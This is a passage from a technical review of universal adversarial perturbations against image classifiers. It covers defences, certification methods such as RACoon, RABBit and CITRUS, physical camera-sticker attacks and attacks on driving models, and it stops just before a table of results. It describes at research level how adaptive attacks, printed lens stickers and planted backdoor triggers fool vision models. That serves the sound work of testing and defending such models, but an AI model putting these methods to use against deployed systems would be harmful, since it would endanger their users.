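False alarms are a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images carry the pattern, TwinNet would reject about 73 of them and about 610 clean images. The detector is more useful against an attack that affects a whole sequence, such as a sticker on a camera lens. In 20 frames it would raise about 15 alarms with the sticker and about one without it. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's errors would tend to occur together, but the difference in the number of alarms would usually still be clear.

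Ruan and Dai argue that an attacker will find it hard to fool both networks at once because the networks exchange no data. But an attacker who has both networks doesn't need that exchange. The cosine has a gradient, so the attacker can use it as D in the formula above and look for a pattern that causes errors while the networks still disagree. Ruan and Dai report no such attack.

### Repairing the weights with a few clean images

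Democratic Training, a method by Sun and colleagues, changes the finished network itself. The defender needs a set of clean images at most 5% the size of the training set, but doesn't need to generate universal perturbations or guess which label the attacker wants.

The method builds on their finding, described earlier, that universal perturbations lower the entropy of a network's deep layers. It alters each clean image in small steps, within a budget, to lower the entropy of one deep layer. It then trains the network to label both versions correctly, using the loss

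α · L(altered image) + (1 − α) · L(clean image)

where α is between 0 and 1. The repair took between 7 and 36 minutes per network.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues repaired seven networks and attacked each with patterns aimed at eight randomly chosen labels. The average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy dropped by about two points. Their threat model gives the attacker white-box access, but this experiment used patterns made for the unrepaired networks.

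An appendix has the more important test. Sun and colleagues ran the same attack again on six of the repaired networks, with the same settings and target labels. Combining these results with the earlier ones gives the following success rates:

| Network and data | Original network | Repaired, old patterns | Repaired, fresh patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
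| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Average | 77.0% | 2.6% | 23.6% |

(The appendix gives the average for the original networks as 81.3%, which doesn't match the figures for the individual networks.)

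The repair clearly helps, since the attacker's success rate falls by more than two thirds even with fresh patterns. But fresh patterns still succeed about nine times as often as old ones. Sun and colleagues call the remaining rate "very low", which doesn't fit a network that gives the attacker's chosen label to 41% of images. Fresh patterns also reduce the repaired networks' average accuracy from about 79% on clean images to 49%.

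The 23.6% figure is only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Sun and colleagues tried two other ways of making fresh patterns on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Average-loss ascent, the method of Mummadi and colleagues, succeeded on 16.5% of images, more than the 11.5% in the table. A method that trains a pattern generator succeeded on only 1.1%, so an evaluator who used it alone would have thought the repair almost perfect. SGA did about as well as the main attack on the original networks, but Sun and colleagues do not report using it to make fresh patterns.

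They also designed an attack to get around the repair. It searches for a pattern that produces the chosen label while keeping the deep layer's entropy close to normal. Such patterns worked well on the original ResNet-50, where one version succeeded on 74.5% of images with entropy slightly higher than that of clean images. On the repaired network, the success rate was below 1% for every version.

Sun and colleagues conclude that knowing how the defence works doesn't help the attacker. However, they appear to have made these patterns on the original network too. This attacker knew the idea behind the defence but didn't have the repaired weights, and did much worse than one who reran the standard attack on those weights. The experiment also shows that a universal perturbation can succeed without lowering the entropy at all, which raises a question about why the repair works.

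For attacks that accept any wrong label, the average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, though VGG-19's predictions still changed on 56% of images. The perturbations seem to come from the original networks, so the fooling rate for new ones made against the defended networks is unknown.

### When the supplier is the attacker

In the setting *AdaptGuard* considers, the defender should expect a perturbation made before the model was adapted. A client obtains a trained network from a supplier and adapts it to new conditions, using only their own unlabelled images. A malicious supplier can make a universal perturbation before handing the network over and later use it against the adapted version. The supplier knows the original weights and training data but doesn't see the adapted weights.

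A supplier can also plant a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images and giving them all the same label, so that the network learns to produce that label whenever the trigger appears. Like a universal perturbation, the trigger is one fixed pattern that works on many images, but it exploits a weakness the attacker created deliberately rather than one left by ordinary training.

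In this defence, the client starts with a different network that has public ImageNet weights and trains it to match the supplied network's outputs on the client's own images. The training includes per-input perturbations, which start small and grow. The client then adapts this new network instead of the supplied one.

The tests on Office, a collection of pictures of office objects, used a common adaptation method called SHOT. The figures are accuracies under attack:

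| Defence | Pattern from the 2016 algorithm | Pattern from a generator | Backdoor, blended image | Backdoor, added signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 57.6% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.7% | 75.8% | 37.1% | 60.5% |
| AdaptGuard | 85.1% | 76.1% | 61.5% | 60.5% |

AdaptGuard does no better than ordinary adversarial training against universal perturbations, and it lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 85.8%, while adversarial training lowers it only to 88.2%. AdaptGuard does better against backdoors, but when the adaptation method is SHOT, it does so for only one of the two kinds. With NRC, another adaptation method, it was well ahead on both kinds.

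The pattern from the 2016 algorithm lowered the undefended supplied network's accuracy by 37 points, from 79.1% to 42.4%. After the client adapted the network with SHOT and no defence, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only 20 points, from 88.8% to 69.2%. This ordinary retraining removed nearly half of the damage, although its purpose was to fit the client's images. A defence that changes the weights should therefore get credit for robustness only if it beats ordinary retraining in tests with old patterns.

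A supplier who can guess what the client's images look like could do better than reuse an old pattern. Adaptation methods and ImageNet weights are public, so the supplier could carry out the client's steps in advance and make a pattern for the resulting network. The medical-imaging experiments described earlier also suggest that public starting weights make attacks easier.

### A "white-box" attacker who lacks part of the system

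Many developers now start with a public encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and train a small classifier on those features for their own task. An attacker can download the same encoder and look for a pattern that disrupts its features without knowing the developer's task.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, defend against this with three encoders. Two are public ones that the defender fine-tunes on perturbed images. The defender trains the third privately on clean images only. Each encoder has its own small classifier, and the system takes a weighted average of the three answers. If m is the highest probability in one classifier's answer, that answer's weight is proportional to

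m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

An answer with m = 0.9 therefore gets six times the weight of one with m = 0.5. Lei and colleagues expect the clean-trained encoder to be more confident on clean images and the other two on perturbed ones.

The "semi-black-box" attacker has one of the two public encoders, and the "white-box" attacker has both. In the semi-black-box tests with a budget of 10, average accuracy under attack rose from 13.1% to 87.0% for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and then used to read house numbers.

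One would expect the white-box attacker to do more damage. These are the accuracies under attack when the defender's public encoders were BYOL and NNCLR, named after the methods used to train them:

| Task | Attacker has BYOL | Attacker has NNCLR | Attacker has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| STL-10 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% |
| Animals | 90.5% | 86.7% | 92.1% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 74.0% | 84.7% |
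| 20 ImageNet classes | 64.8% | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| House numbers | 89.2% | 88.5% | 90.4% |

On five of the six tasks, the attacker with both encoders did less damage than an attacker with either one alone. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it and use the earlier pattern. Some of the differences are small and may be due to chance, but the white-box attacker clearly didn't make good use of the extra knowledge. The white-box results therefore can't support the high robustness that Lei and colleagues infer from them.

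This attacker also lacks part of the system. A strict white-box attacker would have the fine-tuned weights of both public encoders, the private encoder, the three small classifiers and the voting rule. Lei and colleagues don't list the private encoder among what their attacker has, and leave unclear whether the attacker has the original or the fine-tuned public weights.

The private encoder matters because it was not trained against perturbations and the voting rule favours confident answers. Suppose a pattern makes the private encoder's classifier choose a wrong label with probability 0.99, while the other two classifiers choose the right label with probability 0.6. The wrong label gets about 73% of the weight and wins. Lei and colleagues found that the private encoder's confidence drops on perturbed images, but those patterns weren't designed to keep its confidence high.

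### When an unaware attacker is a reasonable assumption

A defence tested only with old patterns can still be worth using. Anyone can download a ready-made universal perturbation, as Ruan and Dai did, and apply it without understanding how it works, so a defence against such patterns stops the attacks that need the least skill. Such a defence may also be easy to add, since Democratic Training takes minutes and the rectifier leaves the classifier unchanged.

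Some attackers can't see the defended system. In the AdaptGuard setting, the supplier has no access to the client's final weights. Lei and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker will rarely know which two encoders a defender has chosen, because so many are available.

The argument works best for one organisation with a private defence that outsiders can't query. It is weaker for a product with many customers, because if they all run the same secret filter, one leak lets an attacker make a new pattern that will work against every customer.

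A description of a defence should name the attacker it was tested against. For Democratic Training, it should say that patterns made for the original networks succeed on 2.6% of images after the repair, and that patterns made by the same method for the repaired networks succeed on 23.6%. A buyer who expects attackers only to reuse old patterns can rely on the lower figure, but one who expects the weights to leak should plan for at least the higher one.

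## Proving accuracy under any single shared perturbation

Even if every known attack on a classifier fails, a better one may exist. A certificate is a proof that covers every pattern within a budget, including untried ones. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the proof guarantees the classifier will label correctly. The classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest known attack.

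### What separate proofs leave out

Most certification research deals with per-input attacks. A per-input certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget makes the network mislabel a particular image. These certificates also hold against a universal attacker, so if a developer has proofs for 60 of 100 images, any shared perturbation within that budget leaves at least those 60 correctly labelled.

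The guarantee can be far too low, though. In the earlier example of four numbers on a line, a per-input attacker can cause an error on every number, so a per-input method certifies none of them, but the worst-case accuracy under a single shared shift is 50%.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, introduced the first certification method that takes the sharing into account.

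### Linear bounds and one unknown pattern

The method works with margins. For an image x with correct label y, the margin over a rival label j is the network's score for y minus its score for j. The network is right when every margin is positive. With a pattern v added, each margin becomes a complicated function of v, so Zeng and colleagues replace it with a simpler function that is never larger:

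margin over j at x + v ≥ aⱼ · v + bⱼ, for every v within the budget

Here aⱼ contains one weight per pixel value and bⱼ is a single number. Both depend on the image and the rival label.

The complications come from the network's ReLUs, which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the allowed patterns let z range from −1 to 3. Over that range, the output is never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1, and never above the line 0.75(z + 1). Existing software uses such lines to replace every ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign, then combines them across the layers to produce the weights aⱼ and the number bⱼ.

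A per-input method would next find the worst v for each image separately. The lowest value of the bound is then bⱼ − ε‖aⱼ‖₁, where ‖aⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Zeng and colleagues instead keep v as an unknown that all n images share, and solve

minimise (1/n) · Σ qᵢ over all v within the budget

where qᵢ is 1 if all of image i's bounds are positive at v, and 0 otherwise. The answer is the certified accuracy for those n images.

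For the four numbers on a line, the margins are 1 + v, 3 + v, 1 − v and 3 − v. Each is negative for some v between −4 and 4, but at least two are positive for every v. The minimum accuracy is therefore 50%, which is exact here because the classifier is linear.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns can take any value and others only whole numbers. Besides the qᵢ, it needs a yes-or-no variable for each rival label of each image, to mark the label with the lowest bound. With 100 images and ten labels, these variables and the qᵢ total 1,000, however large the network is. An exact description of the network would need a yes-or-no variable for every uncertain ReLU in every image, which is too many to solve for except in very small networks.

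The linear bounds are somewhat imprecise, so a bound can be negative when the real margin is positive. The program then counts a correctly labelled image as a failure. These errors only lower the certified accuracy, so the guarantee still holds.

### How much sharing adds

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on batches of 100 random images and averaged over three batches. The first figure in each pair below is the certified accuracy from per-input proofs, and the second is from their method. The networks classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

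| Training and budget | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 | 94.00% → 95.00% | 93.33% → 95.33% | 41.67% → 45.33% |
| Normal, 6 | 80.67% → 86.33% | 69.00% → 78.67% | 6.67% → 8.67% |
| Normal, 8 | 52.33% → 63.33% | 40.67% → 52.00% | 0% → 0% |
| Adversarial, 16 | 94.67% → 95.33% | 96.67% → 97.00% | 69.67% → 70.67% |
| Adversarial, 32 | 34.67% → 44.33% | 54.33% → 67.00% | 0% → 0% |

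The largest gains, 10 to 13 points, come at budgets where per-input proofs succeed for roughly a third to a half of the images. At small budgets nearly every image already has its own proof, which leaves little room for improvement. For Conv-big at a budget of 8, the linear bounds are so loose that accounting for the shared perturbation doesn't help.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where both networks had adversarial training. For ResNet-2B, certified accuracy rose from 43.33% to 46.33% at a budget of 1 and from 28.67% to 33.00% at a budget of 3. For ResNet-4B, it rose from 51.00% to 54.67% at a budget of 1, but neither method could certify any images at a budget of 3.

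Conv-big, the largest of the MNIST networks, has the lowest certified accuracy in every row. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the bounds are looser for larger networks. Certified accuracy therefore can't be used to rank network designs by their actual robustness. The paper also compares several training defences on CIFAR-10, but those results are hard to trust because the paper reports clean accuracies of about 99% for ResNet-4B, while much larger networks reached 95% to 96% in the training experiments described earlier.

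The certificate also covers backdoor triggers, which are fixed patterns too. Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger with an l-infinity norm of 5 in an MNIST network. Certified accuracy collapsed before the budget reached 5, much sooner than for the same network trained on clean data. Many triggers are conspicuous marks that change pixel values by up to 255, and the method provides no guarantee at such budgets.

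### From a batch to all future images

The program chooses v using all 100 images in the batch, so its certificate covers an attacker who knows those images. The defender wants a guarantee for the whole distribution, which this certificate does not directly provide.

This looks like a hard statistical problem. There are infinitely many patterns, and the one that does most damage to the batch depends on which images happen to be in it. A bound that had to hold for all patterns at once would need a large safety margin. Zeng and colleagues avoid this with a short argument:

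1. Let v* be the pattern under which the network is least accurate over the whole distribution. Nobody knows v*, but it depends only on the network and the distribution, so it is fixed before anyone draws a sample.
2. For each sampled image, ask whether the linear bounds certify it under v*. The answers are n independent yes-or-no results with the same probability p of a yes. Since the bounds err on the safe side, p is at most the true accuracy under v*.
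3. A concentration inequality limits how far the share of yeses in a sample can exceed p. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the excess is no more than some amount t.
4. The program minimises over all patterns, including v*, so the certified accuracy of the batch is no higher than the share of yeses under v*.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, then, the true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy of the batch minus t. Only one pattern needs the concentration inequality. The correction t is the solution of

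(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ)

At 90% confidence, which means ξ = 0.1, the correction is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000.

For the normally trained Conv-4-layer network at a budget of 6, Zeng and colleagues report a guarantee of 84.73% from 1,000 images. Adding the correction back gives a certified accuracy of about 88.2% on that batch. Their batches of 100 had an average certified accuracy of 78.67%, which would guarantee about 67% after correction. The larger batch's smaller correction accounts for 8 points of the difference between the guarantees. The rest comes from its higher certified accuracy, partly because one pattern is harder to fit to 1,000 images than to 100, and perhaps partly by chance.

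The correction could be smaller. It comes from Bennett's inequality with the variance set to its largest possible value, and the simpler Hoeffding inequality gives 10.7 and 3.4 points instead. An exact binomial calculation would raise the 84.73% to almost 87%. More images shrink the correction towards zero but can't remove the error caused by the linear bounds.

Overfitting, which hurts an attacker with a small sample, helps the defender here. When the program overfits to the batch, it understates the accuracy on new images, which makes the guarantee more conservative.

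The argument requires that the sample be random and come from the distribution the network will face, and that the developer finish the network before drawing the sample. If the input distribution changes, the 90% figure no longer applies.

### Bounding several images together

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately and only at the end require the perturbation to be the same for every image. Later verifiers, which are programs that search for such proofs, apply this requirement earlier.

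RaVeN, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, tracks the differences between the network's responses to different images. If an attacker adds the same v to two images, v cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference doesn't depend on v. The same is true of the difference between their weighted sums in the first layer. After the ReLUs, the difference can depend on v, so RaVeN computes bounds on it layer by layer. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative for both images, both outputs are zero and so is their difference. Tracking differences is considerably more precise but takes a lot of computation, which increases with the number of images. Later comparisons with RaVeN used only five images at a time.

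*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents RACoon, a faster verifier that relies on weighted averages. In the example on a line, the margins for +1 and −1 are 1 + v and 1 − v. Either margin can fall to −3, so neither number can be verified on its own. But the two margins always average 1, so they can't both be negative, and no single shift causes an error on both numbers.

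For a group of images with linear bounds aᵢ · v + bᵢ and weights λᵢ that add up to 1, the lowest possible value of the weighted average is

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε · Σₖ | Σᵢ λᵢaᵢₖ |

where k runs over the pixel values. If G is positive, no pattern within the budget makes the network mislabel the whole group. The last term is small when the images' weights have opposite signs and cancel, which happens when a pattern that harms one image helps another.

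RACoon uses gradient ascent to make G as large as possible, adjusting the weights λᵢ and the slopes α of the lower lines for the ReLUs together. Every allowed choice gives a valid proof, so the search doesn't have to find the best one. A batch of k images has 2ᵏ − 1 possible groups, far too many to try, so RACoon works on a few small groups of images that it almost proved individually. It then passes the improved bounds to the same kind of program as before.

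Banerjee and Singh tested batches of 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images and averaged over ten batches. These are some of the certified accuracies:

| Data and training | Budget | Per-input proofs | Shared pattern, separate bounds | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 20 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, certified (COLT) | 38 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
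| CIFAR-10, certified (IBP), medium network | 3 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, certified (IBP), small network | 6 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

"Certified" here means the developers trained the network to make proofs easier. The fourth column shows results for the method of Zeng and colleagues. RACoon improved on that method by up to 16.5 points on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10, and took less than 12 seconds per batch.

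Not all of the gain comes from sharing, because RACoon tunes the slopes α, while the other two methods in this comparison used fixed ones. In later tests with batches of 50 images, RACoon's lead over the method of Zeng and colleagues was at most 3.6 points. The per-input proofs in those tests also used tuned slopes, which probably explains part of the drop, though the networks and batch sizes were different too.

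### Splitting the problem into cases

Those later tests come from *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024). Their verifier adds branch and bound, a standard technique for per-input proofs. For the ReLU whose input z ranges from −1 to 3, the verifier considers the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the approximate lines. A proof for both cases is a proof for the original problem. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier has to choose the ReLUs that matter most.

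RABBit uses branch and bound in two ways:

- It splits the problem for a group of images together and computes the joint bound in every case, to prove that no pattern fools the whole group.
- It splits the problem for each image separately, which allows more splits per image in the same time. It keeps the weights aᵢ of an existing linear bound and uses the cases to raise the constant bᵢ.

The final program uses the improved bounds. For each group that passed the first test, it also includes the condition that at least one image in the group stays correctly labelled.

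Suresh and colleagues gave every verifier 50 minutes for a batch of 50 images and averaged over ten batches. SABR and DiffAI are two more kinds of certified training:

| Data and training | Budget | Best per-input verifier | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 2 | 80.0% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
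| MNIST, normal | 18 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, SABR | 38 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |

RABBit had the highest certified accuracy on all nine networks in the study, leading by up to 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on MNIST. But the best per-input verifiers, which ignore the fact that the inputs share one perturbation, beat RACoon on every network. For these networks, splitting ReLUs into cases raised certified accuracy more than RACoon's joint bounds did.

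These percentages leave out images that the network mislabels without any perturbation. If a network has 80% clean accuracy, a certified accuracy of 60% in this table would cover 48% of all images.

Restricting the attacker to one shared perturbation seems to raise accuracy by much more than the 1 to 5 points that verifiers can prove. The CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with seven-step adversarial training was about 40 points more accurate under a universal attack than under a per-input one. Stronger attacks of either kind may exist, and no one has analysed that network with a verifier, so the true gap may differ.

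Splitting on a different quantity might give tighter bounds. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RABBit splits on the input to a single ReLU in a single run of the network. Their verifier, SABRE, splits on the difference between two runs, with one case where a ReLU's input is larger in the first run and another where it is larger in the second. In a tiny example network, splitting on a single ReLU bounded the difference between the two outputs from −0.15 to 0.15. Splitting on a difference narrowed this range to −0.067 to 0.15.

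However, SABRE doesn't certify accuracy under universal perturbations. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on global robustness, the requirement that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Two photographs that share a perturbation may look nothing alike. Their difference is already fixed in the first layer, so splitting on differences could help only from the second layer onwards. No one has tested whether SABRE would improve on RABBit.

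None of these methods works on networks as large as those used for ImageNet, where researchers have developed most universal attacks, so the 1,000-class networks in the earlier sections have no certificates of this kind.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

A verifier can bound some networks much more tightly than others, and certified training aims to produce such networks. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel value with a range that covers the whole budget. It then computes the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer, and trains on the worst combination of scores that the final ranges allow. The ranges grow quickly, so the network has to become very insensitive to its inputs, which lowers its accuracy. SABR reduces this problem by using a much smaller range around one damaging perturbation of each image.

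All of these methods train for per-input attacks. Xu and Singh adapted SABR to universal ones in a method called CITRUS. For each mini-batch of five images, CITRUS does the following:

1. It finds a damaging per-input perturbation for each image.
2. It adds to each image the perturbations made for the other four, which gives 20 perturbed images.
3. It puts a small range around each of the 20 and computes the worst scores that the range allows.
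4. It updates the weights to lower the resulting losses.

Xu and Singh never apply an image's own perturbation to it during training. A pattern that fools only one image is no threat as a universal perturbation, so they train only against patterns that could fool at least two. Any such pattern also fools some other image, so they look for it among the perturbations made for the others. This simplifies the problem a good deal, because one perturbation represents everything that could fool an image, and four other images represent the rest of the distribution. Training alone therefore guarantees nothing, so the certificate comes from running RACoon on the finished network.

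These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. TAPS is another per-input method, which combines adversarial and certified training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.25% | 0.00% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| IBP | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
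| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |

(The paper's introduction gives CITRUS's certified accuracy as 35.62%, which is its clean accuracy on a different data set, TinyImageNet.)

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for the idea behind CITRUS. Leaving out each image's own perturbation raised clean accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered certified accuracy by only 0.2. CITRUS is 1.7 points below SABR in certified accuracy but over 10 points above it in clean accuracy. At a budget of 2, CITRUS led on both measures, with 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy, against 79.76% and 66.62% for TAPS. CITRUS took four to five times as long to train as SABR.

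RACoon certifies five images at a time. For each group, it computes a guaranteed accuracy under the group's worst pattern, and Xu and Singh average the results over the test set. In effect, the attacker gets a new pattern for every five images. The earlier chain of group sizes implies that this can lower the certified accuracy, but not raise it, compared with using one pattern for the whole test set.

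Zeng and colleagues' argument about future images also works for such averages, because each group's result is no higher than that group's accuracy under v*. The correction then depends on the total number of images. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it is about 1.1 points at 90% confidence, so CITRUS's 39.88% becomes a guarantee of about 38.8% for new images from the same distribution.

The 1.51% for class-wise universal training doesn't show that a successful attack exists, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. The need for caution is even clearer in the row for ordinary adversarial training, where certified accuracy is zero even though the similarly trained network of Shafahi and colleagues withstood a universal attack on 86.1% of images.

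CITRUS leaves much less uncertainty about worst-case accuracy. It can't exceed clean accuracy, so for CITRUS it must lie between 39.88% and 63.12% on the test images. Class-wise training is the better choice unless a stronger attack than the one Benz and colleagues ran pushes its accuracy below 63%. A developer who needs a guarantee today has to give up about 32 points of clean accuracy.

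## Whether the assumptions match real attacks

The argument for designing against universal attackers has three premises. Many attackers can't compute a new perturbation for each input in time. They can still apply one fixed pattern to everything the model receives. Defending against them reduces accuracy less than defending against per-input attackers, because they are weaker.

Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, say that most research assumes an unrealistic attacker who knows the input in advance, computes a perturbation for it in real time and combines the two exactly before the model runs. Mummadi and colleagues say that limited success in defending against per-input attacks doesn't mean robustness can't be achieved in a setting that is easier to defend.

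### Speed matters less than access

The first premise mixes up two obstacles, computing speed and access to the input. Speed is the weaker obstacle, because an attacker can train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Training may be slow, but each new image then needs only one forward pass through the generator, just as it needs one through the classifier under attack. An attacker with similar hardware can therefore roughly keep up with the classifier. Even without a generator, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient per image.

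Fast attacks can be weak, though. *UniAda* compares attacks on a driving model called CILRS. One universal pattern moved the predicted steering angle by 29.2° on average, while the one-step method, applied to each image separately, moved it by 1.0°. A slower per-image attack moved it by 16.6°. Adding the universal pattern to every frame would have been a better per-image attack than either.

The main obstacle to a per-input attack is access, because the attacker has to see the input and change it before it reaches the model. Someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens can do neither, however fast their computer is, but a person uploading a photograph to a website with an automatic content filter can do both, and can spend a week on a single picture. The first premise is therefore true of some deployments and false of others.

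Some attackers fall in between. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists several attacks that use projectors or other light sources. An attacker who filmed the scene could keep updating a projected pattern, although the pattern would always lag slightly behind the scene.

### Coloured dots on a lens

The usual example of a real universal attack is *Adversarial camera stickers*, by Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019). They printed coloured dots on transparent film with an office printer and placed the film over a camera lens. They wanted to make a ResNet-50, whose weights they had, mistake every object of one kind for another.

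The lens severely limits the possible patterns. A printed dot with a radius of 0.025 inches appears as a soft, translucent blob with a radius of about 40 pixels in the classifier's 224-pixel-wide images. Below a certain size, shrinking the dot makes the blob fainter but no smaller. Printed dots therefore can't produce the fine noise that universal perturbations for undefended networks tend to look like.

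Li and colleagues describe the effect of one dot on a pixel value x as

new value = (1 − α)·x + α·γ

where γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel, which fades with distance from the centre. They photographed scenes with and without a dot, for 50 dots, and fitted the size, opacity and fading to what the camera recorded. They then fixed these properties, so the attacker could choose only each dot's position and one of ten colours. A sticker with six dots has 18 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 for an unrestricted pattern. To choose them, the search tried every colour at 2,025 positions for one dot at a time, kept the best, and finally adjusted the positions using gradients.

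They made five stickers and filmed 1,000 frames of an object through each one, from various angles and distances:

| Object and intended label | Correct | Intended label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign as envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
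| Coffee mug as candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

The attack clearly works outside a computer, since ordinary errors would rarely produce the intended label so often. The rates are less certain than 1,000 frames might suggest, because each video shows the same object over and over. There are also no results for the same scenes without a sticker, so some of the errors may not be due to the attack. On varied ImageNet photographs, with the dots added digitally, the keyboard sticker produced "mouse" 36% of the time. (The 49.6% in the paper's abstract matches a digital test with ten dots, more than the physical stickers had.)

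These results only partly support the second premise. A sticker puts the same dots on every frame, but the amount it changes a pixel, α(γ − x), depends on the scene. With an opacity of 0.3, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, a black dot lowers a pixel value of 200 by 60 and a value of 20 by only 6. The attacker also has to know which kind of object to attack, because each sticker targets one class.

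A change of 60 is far above the usual l-infinity budget of 8 or 10. A proof of robustness to every pattern within a budget covers stickers only if the budget allows every change a sticker can make, and a budget of 8 doesn't. Most patterns within that budget are also too fine for the lens, so a sticker can't produce them. A defender who trains at that budget therefore spends effort on many patterns irrelevant to stickers and may still be vulnerable to sticker attacks.

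The physical limits make the attack weaker. When Li and colleagues let the search choose any colour, size and opacity, a pattern that made the classifier label street signs as "projector" succeeded on 83% of ImageNet images. The printable six-dot patterns for street signs had an average success rate of 33% over 50 target labels.

Anyone who can reach the lens could cover it. A sticker has an advantage over covering the lens only if the attacker wants to cause a particular error or wants the camera to seem normal. Li and colleagues think most people would mistake the sticker's dots for dust.

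### Patterns that still work after they move

An attacker who can add a detailed pattern may still not control exactly how it reaches the model. A film can slip or rotate, and changing light can alter its contrast. Xu and Singh therefore look for a pattern u that works after a random transformation τ, so the model receives x + τ(u) for each image x. They maximise the average success over images and transformations.

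Their main measure is strict. A transformed copy of the pattern counts as a success only if it changes the label on more than 60% of test images. They estimate the share of successful copies from random samples, and to be within ψ of the true share with probability at least 1 − φ, they need

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples. With ψ and φ both 0.05, n is 738.

These are the shares of successful copies for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. "Simple averaging" means ordinary gradient steps averaged over random transformations. The robust method takes repeated steps on each batch until the estimated share is high enough:

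| Transformation of the pattern | Original 2016 method | Simple averaging | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Slight rotation, scaling and lighting changes | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Five kinds of change together | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

(Every figure here is a multiple of 1/103 after rounding, so the table may come from 103 samples instead of 738. The margin of error would then be about 13 points.)

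By this measure, a rotation that a person might barely notice ruins an ordinary pattern. A copy that fools the model on 59% of images still counts as a failure, so a score of zero doesn't mean the pattern became harmless. This fits Park and colleagues' earlier finding that universal patterns keep some of their effect when shifted.

So misalignment is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. The attacker doesn't need to know the conditions in advance. Xu and Singh trained one pattern on random mixtures of simple distortions of colour, shape and frequency. At least 58.3% of its copies succeeded under each kind of change they tested, including fog, blur and JPEG compression. A pattern trained only for fog succeeded more often in fog (95.2% against 78.8%), but only 3.9% of its copies succeeded after JPEG compression.

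Xu and Singh ran all these tests digitally because they had no equipment to print detailed transparent stickers. They also limited the patterns' Euclidean norm rather than the l-infinity norm. Their results are a much better answer to the objection about misalignment and light than to the one about the lens, which blurs a printed dot into a blob more than a third as wide as the image.

### Driving models

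*UniAda* follows several parts of the specification closely. The attacker knows the model's weights, may change every pixel, and keeps to an l-infinity budget of 2 for simulated videos and 5 for real ones. A single pattern must make the model both steer right and accelerate. The search keeps adjusting how much each goal counts so that neither dominates.

The average errors over seven videos per model were:

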